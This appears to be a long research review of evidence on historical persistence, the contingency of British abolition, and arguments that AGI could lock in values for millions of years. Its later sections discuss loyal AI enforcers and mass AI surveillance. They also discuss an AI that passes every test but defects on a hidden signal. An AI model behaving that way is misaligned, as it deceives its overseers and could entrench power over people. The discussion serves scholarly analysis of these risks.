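Neither the mistrust study nor the Italian study is secure. For the mistrust study, Sevilla reports a correlation of -0.19 and a causal effect of -0.10, but the causal result is no longer significant without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. He still trusts it because those respondents make up much of the sample. The Italian study linked self-government in the Middle Ages to civic behaviour today, but its main results did not hold up well. Sevilla pooled his own estimate, based on which cities received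 gold medals for resisting fascism between 1943 and 1945. He was "cautiously optimistic but not convinced" about it.

Sevilla found the strongest correlation in a study of the medieval Church. Countries that spent longer under the Western Church are more individualistic today, and the same pattern appears among the children of immigrants in Europe, who grew up away from their parents' countries. But the study had no natural experiment to show that the Church was the cause.

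He judged that the seven papers provide moderate evidence of long-term effects passed on by parents. Parents pass on genes as well as culture, and studies of immigrants' children cannot separate the two.

Sevilla could not tell whether the effects fade over time. Effects measured over longer periods were not visibly smaller, but the seven studies were too few and too different to reveal a pattern. Individual studies also have puzzling results. German towns where Jews were attacked during the Black Death had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s and 1930s, yet the medieval attacks were only very weakly correlated with anti-Jewish riots in the nineteenth century.

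This is the most serious gap in the review for value lock-in. An effect of 0.11 might be permanent, or it might be what remains of a much larger one. If the effect halves every 200 years, it will be about 0.003 in a thousand years, which is negligible in practice.

### How neighbouring places create false correlations

Nearby places tend to have similar climates, religions and incomes. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation, and it can make unrelated things look connected. If slave exports were highest in one part of a continent and trust happens to be lowest there for some other reason, the two will be correlated. A large sample doesn't solve the problem, because a town that closely resembles its neighbour adds little new information.

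Conley and Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024; published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025) shows how large the problem can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome" that varied smoothly across the map but were unrelated to each other. They then calculated the t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as significant, because chance should produce one only 5% of the time. With no correction for spatial autocorrelation, 38% of the simulations gave a value that high, and 8% gave one above 4. Nearby towns were so alike that, for estimating an average, the 250 towns carried about as much information as twelve independent ones.

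Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published persistence studies. They added variables that capture broad geographical patterns, such as the difference between northern and southern Italy, and grouped the observations into a few large regions, usually four. With four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level. Most of the original papers had reported p-values of about 0.001 or less, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong no more than about once in a thousand times. After these changes, two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level.

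If none of the 30 effects were real, chance would still make one or two significant at 5% and about three at 10%, so the four survivors are weak evidence by themselves. But 25 of the 30 corrected p-values are below 0.5, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Many real effects that are too small to detect individually could produce this pattern. Selection could also produce it, because journals published these studies when the same data seemed to show an effect.

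The mistrust study did badly in this test, with a p-value of 0.58. Conley and Kelly tested only its basic link between slave exports and trust in neighbours, with added controls for three regions of Nigeria. They did not test the natural experiment or the comparison of people who had moved, and they warn that other results in a paper may be more reliable than the one they tested.

A result that is no longer significant does not show that history had no effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.11 and the standard error is 0.10. With four regions, an estimate would have to exceed 0.32 to be significant, so most studies would miss the effect. Conley and Kelly conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

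### Voth's defence of the field

Voth wrote before this paper, in reply to the first version of Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, from 2019. He accepted that spatial autocorrelation is a real problem but thought Kelly had greatly exaggerated it. Kelly had tested the first and simplest result in each paper, which lacked the controls meant to deal with geography. For a paper linking Protestantism to higher literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia, random spatial noise did better than the simple result in 56% of Voth's simulations, but better than the full result in only 1%. Voth also complained that Kelly had picked the outcomes that looked most fragile. The study of medieval pogroms, which Voth co-wrote, used five measures of later antisemitism, and Kelly tested only votes for the Nazis.

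The first objection does not apply to the later paper, because Conley and Kelly chose results with the full set of controls. The Prussian study still has a p-value of 0.12 after their correction. The second objection still applies, because they again tested only the Nazi vote. Even so, the pogrom study was one of the four studies that survived, as was another paper by Voth and colleagues about the Spanish Inquisition.

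Voth had also argued that an existing correction for spatial autocorrelation, which Conley himself devised in 1999, was good enough. In the new simulations it helped considerably but still left far too many false positives when neighbouring places were very similar.

On this point Voth has since moved closer to the critics. Becker, Boll and Voth (2025), in *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions*, acknowledge that standard corrections fail when spatial dependence is strong, and they offer software for a newer method. The *Stata Journal* published a version in 2026 as *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*. They tried the method on American data about children's chances of earning more than their parents. In their results, eight of the 22 factors that were significant before the correction were not significant afterwards, although they described such losses as rare.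 These data are not direct evidence about persistence over centuries. Becker and colleagues planned to test influential studies next, which would answer Conley and Kelly more directly.

The critics currently have the stronger statistical argument, and *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026), a survey of methods, cites their paper as a warning that neglecting spatial correlation can make findings spurious. Voth's other argument is harder to dismiss. He trusts studies more when they measure nearly the same trait at both dates, or when they follow people who moved, because direct evidence shows that children resemble their parents in traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. But parents' attitudes explained only 7% to 11% of the variation in their children's, so family resemblance alone would not preserve a trait for centuries.

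### The histories that nobody writes up

Persistence studies also have a selection problem, because researchers mostly look for the origins of differences that still exist. A custom that died out in 1700 leaves no modern outcome to explain. And if economists compare twenty historical events with twenty modern outcomes, about twenty of the 400 pairs will be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Voth concedes this. He points out that witch-hunts ought to have affected later attitudes to women for the same reasons that pogroms might have affected later antisemitism, but he knew of no paper that reported such a link. He suspects that the link cannot be shown, and that such failures are seldom published. In one of the few published cases, the descendants of people who had lived under the well-organised Kuba kingdom in central Africa were no more honest than their neighbours, although the theory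 predicted they would be.

Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, criticise the field for overlooking "anti-persistence", meaning institutions that changed, and for skipping the centuries between the two dates that a study compares. Examples of change are easy to find. The sugar islands of the Caribbean were once among the richest places in the world but no longer are, and attitudes to homosexuality, smoking and sex before marriage have changed radically in about forty years. The influence of the past on national income can also weaken with time. Voth reports that income at earlier dates explains up to 64% of the differences in income between countries in 1998, but income in 1500 explains only 20%.

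Skipping the years in between can also make a revival look like continuity. Ottoman armies plundered many Austrian towns on their way to Vienna in 1529 and 1683. For most of the twentieth century, these towns voted no further to the right than others. They began to vote further right than others after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party campaigned against letting Turkey join the European Union. Comparing the sieges only with recent elections would suggest that a hatred had lasted for more than three centuries, when in fact politicians had revived an old memory.

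One case Voth describes is much closer to technological lock-in. Most Roman towns in Britain collapsed after the legions left, while those in France survived. When trade recovered in the Middle Ages, new British towns grew up in places that ships could reach, but French towns stayed on their worse Roman sites for centuries because nobody paid the one-off cost of moving. Britain avoided this only because its Roman towns had collapsed.

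### Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

Britain ended slavery without any such collapse. For most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all regarded it as permanent. In the late 1780s a small group in London began to campaign against it. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, and the British navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trading. If abolition could easily not have happened, a few people's choices can decide which values prevail for generations.

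The historian Wyman-McCarthy traces the dispute over why Britain abolished slavery in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s refuted the claim about profits by showing that the slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The claim about free-market ideas has held up better, and historians still disagree about how much wider social changes had doomed slavery before the activists began.

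Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) is the main source for the view that the movement was contingent. Many Britons had long felt that slavery was wrong, but few had done anything about it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this. Both sides had argued about liberty and slavery, and losing the colonies made Britons ask what their empire was for. Several groups then found that opposing slavery also served their other aims. Evangelicals, for example, wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their denominational identity. Without the war, the movement might not have started when it did, and Brown calls its origins "deeply contingent".

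MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, and infers that values are open to change again today and that technologies such as AI could lock them in. But Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasises an unusual moment, while MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists. Benjamin Lay, MacAskill's own hero, fits Brown's account better, because his conviction was not enough without the right circumstances. Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, devoted himself to turning other Quakers against it decades before the American Revolution, and most people mocked him. Wyman-McCarthy adds that recent historians describe several overlapping movements, Black and white, instead of a single one, and suggests that MacAskill could have learned more from how they succeeded.

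Almost all historians now accept that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. This is good evidence that the timing was contingent, but much weaker evidence about the final outcome. If Britain had kept its American colonies, a similar movement might have begun fifty years later or never, and Brown's evidence fits both possibilities. A fifty-year delay would have mattered enormously to the people enslaved during it. But an argument about values lasting for thousands of years requires that no later opportunity for such a movement would have come.

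Other countries are little help in deciding between the two, because Britain used its navy to press its own decision on everyone else. The American regions that settled on different railway gauges had decided separately.

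## How much do arguments about AI value lock-in rest on this history?

Most of the argument that AI could lock in values for a very long time would hold even if every famous case of inefficient technological lock-in turned out to be mistaken. Writers on AI compare it with keyboards and railways, and those comparisons would be much weaker. But the main argument is about why societies changed in the past and whether AI could stop them from changing, and its evidence comes mostly from the history of governments.

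### What counts as value lock-in?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses lock-in to explain what an existential catastrophe is. He describes humanity losing its potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Those futures might contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a form with little or no value. He defines lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change.

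Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It objects that Ord's definition depends on who is supposed to be unable to make the change. For example, a council of AI systems might have the legal power to repeal a constitution but never do so, because its builders gave it no wish to.

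Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by probability. A feature of the future is locked in at some moment if a very well-informed observer would have been unsure before that moment how the feature would turn out, and would see far fewer likely outcomes afterwards. In value lock-in, the feature is the range of values that powerful actors hold, and the narrowing has to last for at least millions of years. They acknowledge as a drawback that the definition covers both a society that hurriedly fixed its first guess and one that reflected for centuries and would still listen to a good argument.

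In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence". He thinks "lock-in" suggests that nobody can get out, whereas some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course but never choose to. The term also suggests that society stops changing. If AI made either the United States or China dominant, the winner's system of government might change a great deal afterwards, yet which country won could still affect how good the future is. MacAskill's phrase applies when an event could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and those effects change how good we should expect the future to be.

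Value lock-in need not be bad, since a permanent guarantee of human rights could satisfy either of the last two definitions. But value lock-in has to last much longer than any technology economists have discussed. QWERTY is about 150 years old, and a million years is nearly 7,000 times as long.

### The argument by analogy

People argue from analogy, from mechanism and from motive that AI could lock in values, and each argument needs different evidence. The argument from analogy has three premises.

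1. Many institutions and technologies were easy to change when they were new and hard to change later.
2. The world's values, or its ways of using AI, are still at the early stage.
3. They will harden as the earlier systems did, so choices made now will last.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. The examples sourced in its *End Notes* include the American constitution and the New Testament but not QWERTY. A fourth-century Greek Bible still contained Barnabas and The Shepherd, two books that are no longer in the New Testament. MacAskill had planned to use persistence studies too, but dropped them after commissioning Sevilla's review.

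The US Constitution is a less clear example of lock-in than it seems. James Madison proposed its most recent amendment, on congressional pay, in 1789. In 1982 an undergraduate named Gregory Watson found it and argued in an essay that the states could still ratify it. He wrote to senators until one took up the cause, and the amendment became law in 1992. One student could therefore restart a process that had been dormant for almost two centuries, although only on a minor matter. Counting amendments also leaves out the changes judges make by reinterpreting the text.

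Recent papers on AI borrow more directly from the economics of technology. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) cites QWERTY as the kind of case that path dependence theory first explained, and applies the theory to people whose habits with language models form around a few early attempts. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) describes AI as far more complex than railways and predicts that early technical and ethical decisions will leave "foundational imprints" on later systems.

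*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's equation to people who delegate their thinking to AI. The benefit to each user is U = P(n)/C + rn, where P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, n is the number of users and r is the gain from each other person who delegates. Quality falls as n rises, because errors spread undetected and people become worse at judging the results.

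Suppose C is 0.5 and each new user lowers quality by 0.01, which reduces the benefit by 0.02. If r is 0.03, delegation still becomes more attractive with every user, even though the work gets worse. If r is 0.01, delegation becomes less attractive as it spreads, which limits its spread. The equation describes how reliance on AI could become locked in, but whether this happens depends on r, which we cannot learn from the history of keyboards.

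Suppose that QWERTY, VHS, light-water reactors and petrol cars were all as good as their rivals. The first premise would still have some support from technology, because railway gauges show that a small early choice can last even when neither option is much better. But it would have no technological evidence that people get stuck with something worse. The political and religious examples would remain, but MacAskill chose them because they lasted, so they have the same selection problem as persistence studies.

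The philosopher Eric Schliesser attacks the second premise. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is, and elsewhere describes the modern world as having a single global culture. Schliesser also reinterprets one of MacAskill's main examples, the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when many philosophies competed before Confucianism prevailed. Historians also call that time the Warring States period. If ideas were diverse because no empire could suppress the others, then divided power kept values malleable, and the age of the system had little to do with it. The third premise would then be unreliable, since values would harden only if power became concentrated.

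### The argument by mechanism

Finnveden and colleagues make a different argument, which does not need AI to resemble any earlier technology.

1. Societies changed in the past because of identifiable causes, such as invasion, the death of rulers, new technology and rebellion.
2. AGI could remove these causes or make them very weak.
3. No other cause of change would be strong enough to take their place.

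The first premise is about political history, and the second is about what AI systems could do, such as storing a set of values exactly and enforcing it. If we rejected every case of inefficient technological lock-in, all three premises would be just as well supported. The escapes from technological lock-in even support the argument slightly, because American railways and car makers both changed course only after an outside shock.

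Anyone who argues that AI could lock in values has to explain why no government or ideology has made itself permanent so far. Finnveden and colleagues list four causes of past instability and suggest how each might disappear.

| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government or something similarly broad |
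| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems that do not die |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | An end to major inventions, or a coalition too strong for any invention to threaten |
| Rebellion | Soldiers or officials overthrow a government or let others do it | Loyal AI systems in place of the people a government depends on |

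Nobody disputes that these factors mattered, but it is unclear how much each did. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist states. According to 80,000 Hours, he gives an 80% chance that if Stalin had stopped ageing, he would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. He analysed how long leaders stay in power and estimated that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer. *Forever Leaders*, an online discussion, explains that this is because dictators usually lose power for reasons other than death.

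Sandberg's estimate is good evidence against the claim that immortality alone would make dictatorships permanent. It is weaker evidence against the full argument, because the causes of a ruler's removal interact. Suppose that each year a ruler has a one-in-12 chance of losing power to a coup or invasion and a one-in-24 chance of dying of age. The average reign is then about eight years. Ending ageing raises it to about 12, a gain of four years, as in Sandberg's estimate. Ending coups and invasions while rulers still age raises it to about 24. If both end, nothing in the example removes the ruler.

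The most durable rulers could also gain far more time than the average. If a hundred dictators gained an average of four years each, the whole 400-year gain could come from two who each ruled 200 years longer. So Caplan's figure for Stalin, who was unusually secure, and Sandberg's average could both be right. But Caplan's figure is a personal judgement about one man, whereas Sandberg had data on many rulers.

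The third premise is the weakest. Finnveden and colleagues say their list is not meant to be complete, and the list explains the fall of governments better than it explains changes in values. Attitudes to homosexuality and smoking changed in countries where there was no invasion and no overthrow of the government. Britain abolished slavery through its existing Parliament. Argument, imitation and the replacement of one generation by the next can change a society's values while its institutions survive, so a ruler who wanted to lock in values would have to control those processes too.

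Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has a longer list that includes the turnover of generations, limits on what governments can monitor, natural disasters, and elected governments' wish to improve people's lives. He thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history.

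Karnofsky's main doubt concerns competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still face an attack from outside, and better technology helps the attacker too. The economist Robin Hanson had pressed this point against him, and later criticised MacAskill's account in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might end. The first country to automate research could gain a lead equal to several centuries of progress, the great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack. All three are possible, but they are forecasts about technology that does not exist, and the historical record offers little help in judging them.

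Schliesser raises a similar objection about politics. Finnveden and colleagues claim that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser thinks it utopian to expect rivals to agree on this, especially under the strain of climate change. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that relies on consent, but it does not affect the claim that such an institution is feasible, which is all Finnveden and colleagues set out to defend. It also does not apply to a single country that gets far enough ahead to impose its will. MacAskill expects AGI to make one country or alliance dominant, which would make agreement unnecessary.

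### Does past change predict future change?

MacAskill argues that although civilisation has changed constantly so far, it will not necessarily keep changing. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot, and to a ball rolling over hills, which comes to rest in some valley.

The comparison shows that long-lasting change can stop, but it gives no reason to think that change in society will. People expect a roulette ball to settle because they know about friction and have watched many balls settle, whereas nobody has watched another civilisation settle. In society, technologies that remove the causes of change would have to play the role of friction, so the reply is only as strong as the argument by mechanism.

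Finnveden and colleagues offer a more formal reason. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of one in 1,000 a year, the probability is 63% after a thousand years and more than 99.99% after ten thousand. But the argument holds only if the society cannot leave that state. If it had a one-in-100 chance each year of leaving, it would spend only about 9% of its time there in the long run. Every government in history has had some chance each year of ending, so the argument depends on whether AGI could bring that chance close to zero.

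Past instability is strong evidence that wealth, armies and secret police are not enough to make a regime permanent, but it is weaker evidence about a regime with tools that no one has had before. Still, earlier inventions that helped rulers also helped other people. Schliesser points out that writing let ideas last for thousands of years and also led to a great many new ones. Anyone who expects AI only to preserve existing ideas needs to explain why, for example by showing that one group will control it.

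The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical about long-term effects more generally. Longtermists hold that the best choices are often those with the best consequences in the very distant future. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2023) argues that this is true of far fewer decisions than they think, partly because most effects fade. Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of heavily bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam, where researchers could find no effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later.

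The bombed cities are good evidence that a society can absorb an enormous shock. They are less relevant to value lock-in, because nobody was trying to keep the cities in ruins and their residents had strong reasons to rebuild. The disagreement can be put in terms of the yearly chance that an effect disappears. If that chance is one in 100, the effect lasts a hundred years on average, however long civilisation survives. If AGI could reduce it to one in a million, the average would be a million years. Thorstad's historical evidence supports a chance of roughly one in 100 for ordinary events, while MacAskill argues that a few events this century could be extraordinary.

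Thorstad's other two reasons apply even if some effects last. People may be unable to predict whether those effects will be good or bad, and they may fail to notice the options that matter most. MacAskill gives an example of the first problem. He thinks the founders of the United States may already have shaped the very distant future, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into institutions that AGI enforces. But nobody in 1787 could have foreseen this, so it could not have been a reason for choosing one constitution over another. Thorstad allows exceptions, such as the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, where astronomers can predict the danger well. People who work on value lock-in would have to show that their predictions are also good enough.

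### The argument by motive

A technology that could preserve values would matter little if nobody wanted to use it. The argument by motive says that somebody would.

1. People with power have often tried to keep it and to protect their values from change.
2. AI would give them better tools for this than anyone has had.
3. At least one of them would succeed before others could prevent it.

The first premise has plenty of support. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938, and he is also said to have sponsored research into prolonging his life. This evidence is independent of the history of keyboards and video recorders, so the premise would still have support if every technological case were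 rejected.

Ord observes that even reasonable moral views often recommend their own lock-in, since a worse view might otherwise replace them. For example, people who dread fascism have a reason to make its return impossible. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that leaders would need far more stable institutions just to survive their natural lifetimes. Making those institutions last much longer might then take little extra effort.

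But the same history is full of failed attempts to entrench values. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic services. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass and executed Catholics. Both wanted to settle the country's religion, but Mary's settlement hardly outlived her. The record is therefore much better evidence that people want to entrench values than that they can, so the evidence for the second premise has to come from the argument by mechanism.

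MacAskill answers that a ruler could secure the distant future in stages. A world government that was safe for 10 years could use them to become safe for the next 20, then for 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This makes the first step easier, but every later step must also succeed, and it takes 17 steps to pass a million years. If each had a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about 42%. At 80% each, it would be about 2%. Longer periods also usually bring more surprises, so a ruler would have to become more secure for each one.

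The third premise is the least certain. Finnveden and colleagues accept that there may be almost nobody who would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. But Karnofsky notes that a society that wants to stay open has to keep refusing lock-in, because accepting it once may be enough. The strength of this argument again depends on whether the result could really be permanent.

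### Stuck users and contented rulers

Users stuck with a poor standard would like to switch together, so better information, a fixed date for switching or a promise that others will follow can help them. None of these would help with a ruler whose values are fixed, because that ruler does not want to change them.

This removes the main reason Liebowitz and Margolis give for expecting bad standards to disappear, which is that somebody can profit by paying people to switch. Suppose a change of government would be worth 1,000 to the citizens and would cost the ruler 200. In principle the citizens could buy the ruler out, but a ruler who gives up power cannot make them keep their promise to pay, and one who cares about a religion or an ideology may not accept any price. The rarity of inefficient lock-in in private markets therefore gives little reason to expect that bad values would be replaced.

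Their test for inefficiency fails here as well. MacAskill thinks that the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because its rulers would have designed them to. If everyone alive were content, nobody would gain from leaving, so the outcome would not count as inefficient under the test. The test also leaves out the people who might have existed under other values. Calling such a world a bad outcome requires a moral standard that does not depend on what its inhabitants want, which economics does not provide.

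Some bad futures would be closer to the keyboard case. Karnofsky describes a world in which competition forces everyone to work and fight for resources, and the most aggressive fill most of the galaxy. The competitors might all prefer a gentler life, but any that slowed down alone would lose. The economics of lock-in applies directly to this world, and so do its remedies, such as the agreement that let the southern American railways change their gauge together. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI might make agreement easier, since rivals could build a system that enforces a compromise. The same system could also make a bad compromise very hard to leave.

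### How much could be settled this century?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is 2,500, and a fall of a third would leave 1,667. This would happen if, by 2100, a well-informed observer had moved from 50% confidence in the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. It would also happen if there were a one-in-three chance that events this century settled the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance that they settled nothing. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a moderate shift that is sure to happen or a less than even chance of total lock-in.

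MacAskill supports his one-third estimate with several judgements. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks advanced AI would then more likely than not cause explosive technological progress, and that this would be fairly likely to concentrate power. He also thinks people who could entrench themselves would probably try. He does not calculate the one-third from these judgements, so it is best read as a summary of his opinion.

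His earlier figures were of the same kind. In 2022 he put the chance of value lock-in at more than 10% this century and more than 80% at some point, if civilisation lasted long enough, and warned that he would probably soon disagree with several of his numbers. The two sets of estimates are hard to compare because the later one also counts events that narrow the range of futures without fixing anyone's values. Neither depends on whether QWERTY or VHS was the worse product. But someone who doubts that AGI could remove the main causes of social change has good reason to put the figure well below a third.

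## Which features of AI could make values last longer than before?

People can copy a program exactly, whereas a belief usually changes a little as it passes from one person to the next. The argument that AGI could lock in values starts from this difference. MacAskill gives an example in which, after AGI arrives, one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a particular constitution forever. It would build an AGI that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. It would put this AGI in charge of the army and the police, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It would also keep copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally start up the original version, which would check whether the AI systems in charge still shared its goals.

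Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems closely enough to trust them. Both designs assume that developers have solved the alignment problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend.

### Exact copies and error correction

A scribe who copies a book by hand makes mistakes, and the next scribe copies them too. A computer can keep several copies, compare them and accept whatever most of them contain. Suppose that each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. With three copies, the chance that at least two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five, the chance of losing the majority is about 0.001%. With fifteen, and a yearly repair of any that have failed, the chance of losing the majority in a million years is below one in a million.

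Finnveden and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes protect data far more efficiently than whole copies do, and that redundancy can also protect calculations. Several machines carry out each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much per step as one of a million.

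This arithmetic works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world. Distance does not help against a flaw that all the copies share, such as a design mistake or a secret instruction inserted before copying. If there is a 0.1% chance of such a flaw, the chance of failure is about 0.1% whether there are five copies or five hundred. The vote cannot reveal the flaw, because every copy gives the same wrong answer.

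Exact storage is still the best-supported part of the case, since it relies on methods that engineers already use. But it protects the data, not how an AI interprets them. For example, an AI told to protect "persons" may one day have to decide whether a copy of a human mind is a person, and its instructions could leave that question open even if they were exactly preserved.

### Minds that can be consulted

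Nobody can find out what the writers of the Bible would have thought about a new technology, because they did not write enough down. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a future institution could store a mind instead of a text. The mind might be a whole-brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to answer as that person would, or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing borderline cases with the institution's founders. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

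A stored mind would settle many questions that a text leaves open, but MacAskill's example also shows that stored minds might give conflicting answers. Madison and Hamilton had defended the Constitution together, yet by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank.

A mind from the distant past would also need to learn about the present before it could judge anything, and its judgement might depend on who taught it. Finnveden and colleagues propose waking several copies, explaining the situation to each in a different way and letting them debate. If all the copies agree, the explanations probably did not determine the result. If they disagree, the founders' values may not settle the question, in which case anyone who chooses an answer is adding to those values.

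### Resetting AI systems to prevent drift

Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. The designers of an AI could leave out some of these influences, but an AI that runs an institution has to keep learning about the world. Learning wouldn't change the AI's goals if it kept them separate from everything else it knew. People don't seem to work like this, since their values are spread across many habits and intuitions. If AGI is similar, new experiences could occasionally change its goals, which is called value drift.

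An institution could limit drift in an AI's values by resetting the AI before it has had time to change. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a hypothetical army, civil service and police force staffed by copies of one trusted emulation. Each copy would work for a short time before being replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. If an AI had a 1% chance of drifting in each month of continuous work, the chance that it had drifted after ten years would be about 70%. If the institution reset it every month, the chance that the current copy had drifted would never rise above 1%, and no copy would inherit the changes of the one before.

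A reset also erases what the AI has learned, which is a problem for jobs that take years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that fresher copies could supervise the AIs that do these jobs. For example, a research AI might study one subject for a long time, while copies that had spent much less time on that subject approved each of its designs.

Resets and votes work well against random drift. They work less well against a good argument, because copies of the same mind will probably respond to it in the same way. A fresh copy would be loyal at first, but it would probably change its values too once somebody told it what its predecessor had learned.

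Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from anything that might change their values. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress. This answer is coherent, but a civilisation that stopped developing technology too early could not leave the Earth before the ageing Sun made it uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues also concede that all sufficiently reflective minds might end up with similar values. In that case, an institution could preserve different values only by refusing to think about some questions.

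In his 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson objected that identical copies would be bad at innovation. Emulations doing different jobs would adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. The single version that is best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also expected that detecting copies whose values had diverged would take a lot of resources.

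These drawbacks matter a great deal if the institution has rivals. Shulman warned that intense competition could force emulations to accept alterations that made them more productive but risked changing their values. An institution without rivals could tolerate inefficiency, so whether resets can control drift depends partly on whether anyone has won the competition for power.

### Staff who will not rebel

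Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from people. These AIs could also watch everyone else, and Shulman imagined one copy of a trusted AI for each resident.

Finnveden and colleagues considered the cost of using AI to watch people around the clock. In 2022, a customer could rent eight powerful GPUs for about $10 an hour, and together these probably calculated at least as fast as a human brain. At that price, watching one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, far too much for a whole population. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After twenty years at those rates, the annual cost per person would be between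 $1 and $2,400. The wide range makes this a poor forecast, and chips are approaching physical limits, but cost is unlikely to remain an obstacle for a rich government.

Loyalty is harder to guarantee than computing power. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such copies could become rivals, because people want things for themselves and each copy might pursue its own power and happiness. They therefore expect a regime to prefer newly designed AI systems to copied people.

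A regime would also have to test the AI systems it designed, for example by simulating a coup and seeing which side they took. But an AI could behave well in every test and misbehave only after receiving a signal that the testers cannot produce. The signal could be the factors of a sufficiently large number, which are practically impossible to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues propose countering this with constant supervision and tools for reading an AI's internal calculations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually make its AI systems highly transparent.

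### Choosing the values of successors

Parents have only a modest influence on their children's attitudes, but the makers of an AI could choose its preferences directly. Most new minds may eventually be AI systems. MacAskill adds that people may become able to choose the preferences of their biological children.

This could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances because older scientists die, not because they change their minds, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If so, a society of well-meaning people could end moral progress by making sure that each new generation shared its current moral views.

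People might also make their own values permanent. A religious believer could remove his ability to doubt, or make himself want to obey a certain teacher and want to keep that desire. He would then have no motive to undo the change. If he also stopped ageing and held a powerful position, his choice could affect other people for a very long time.

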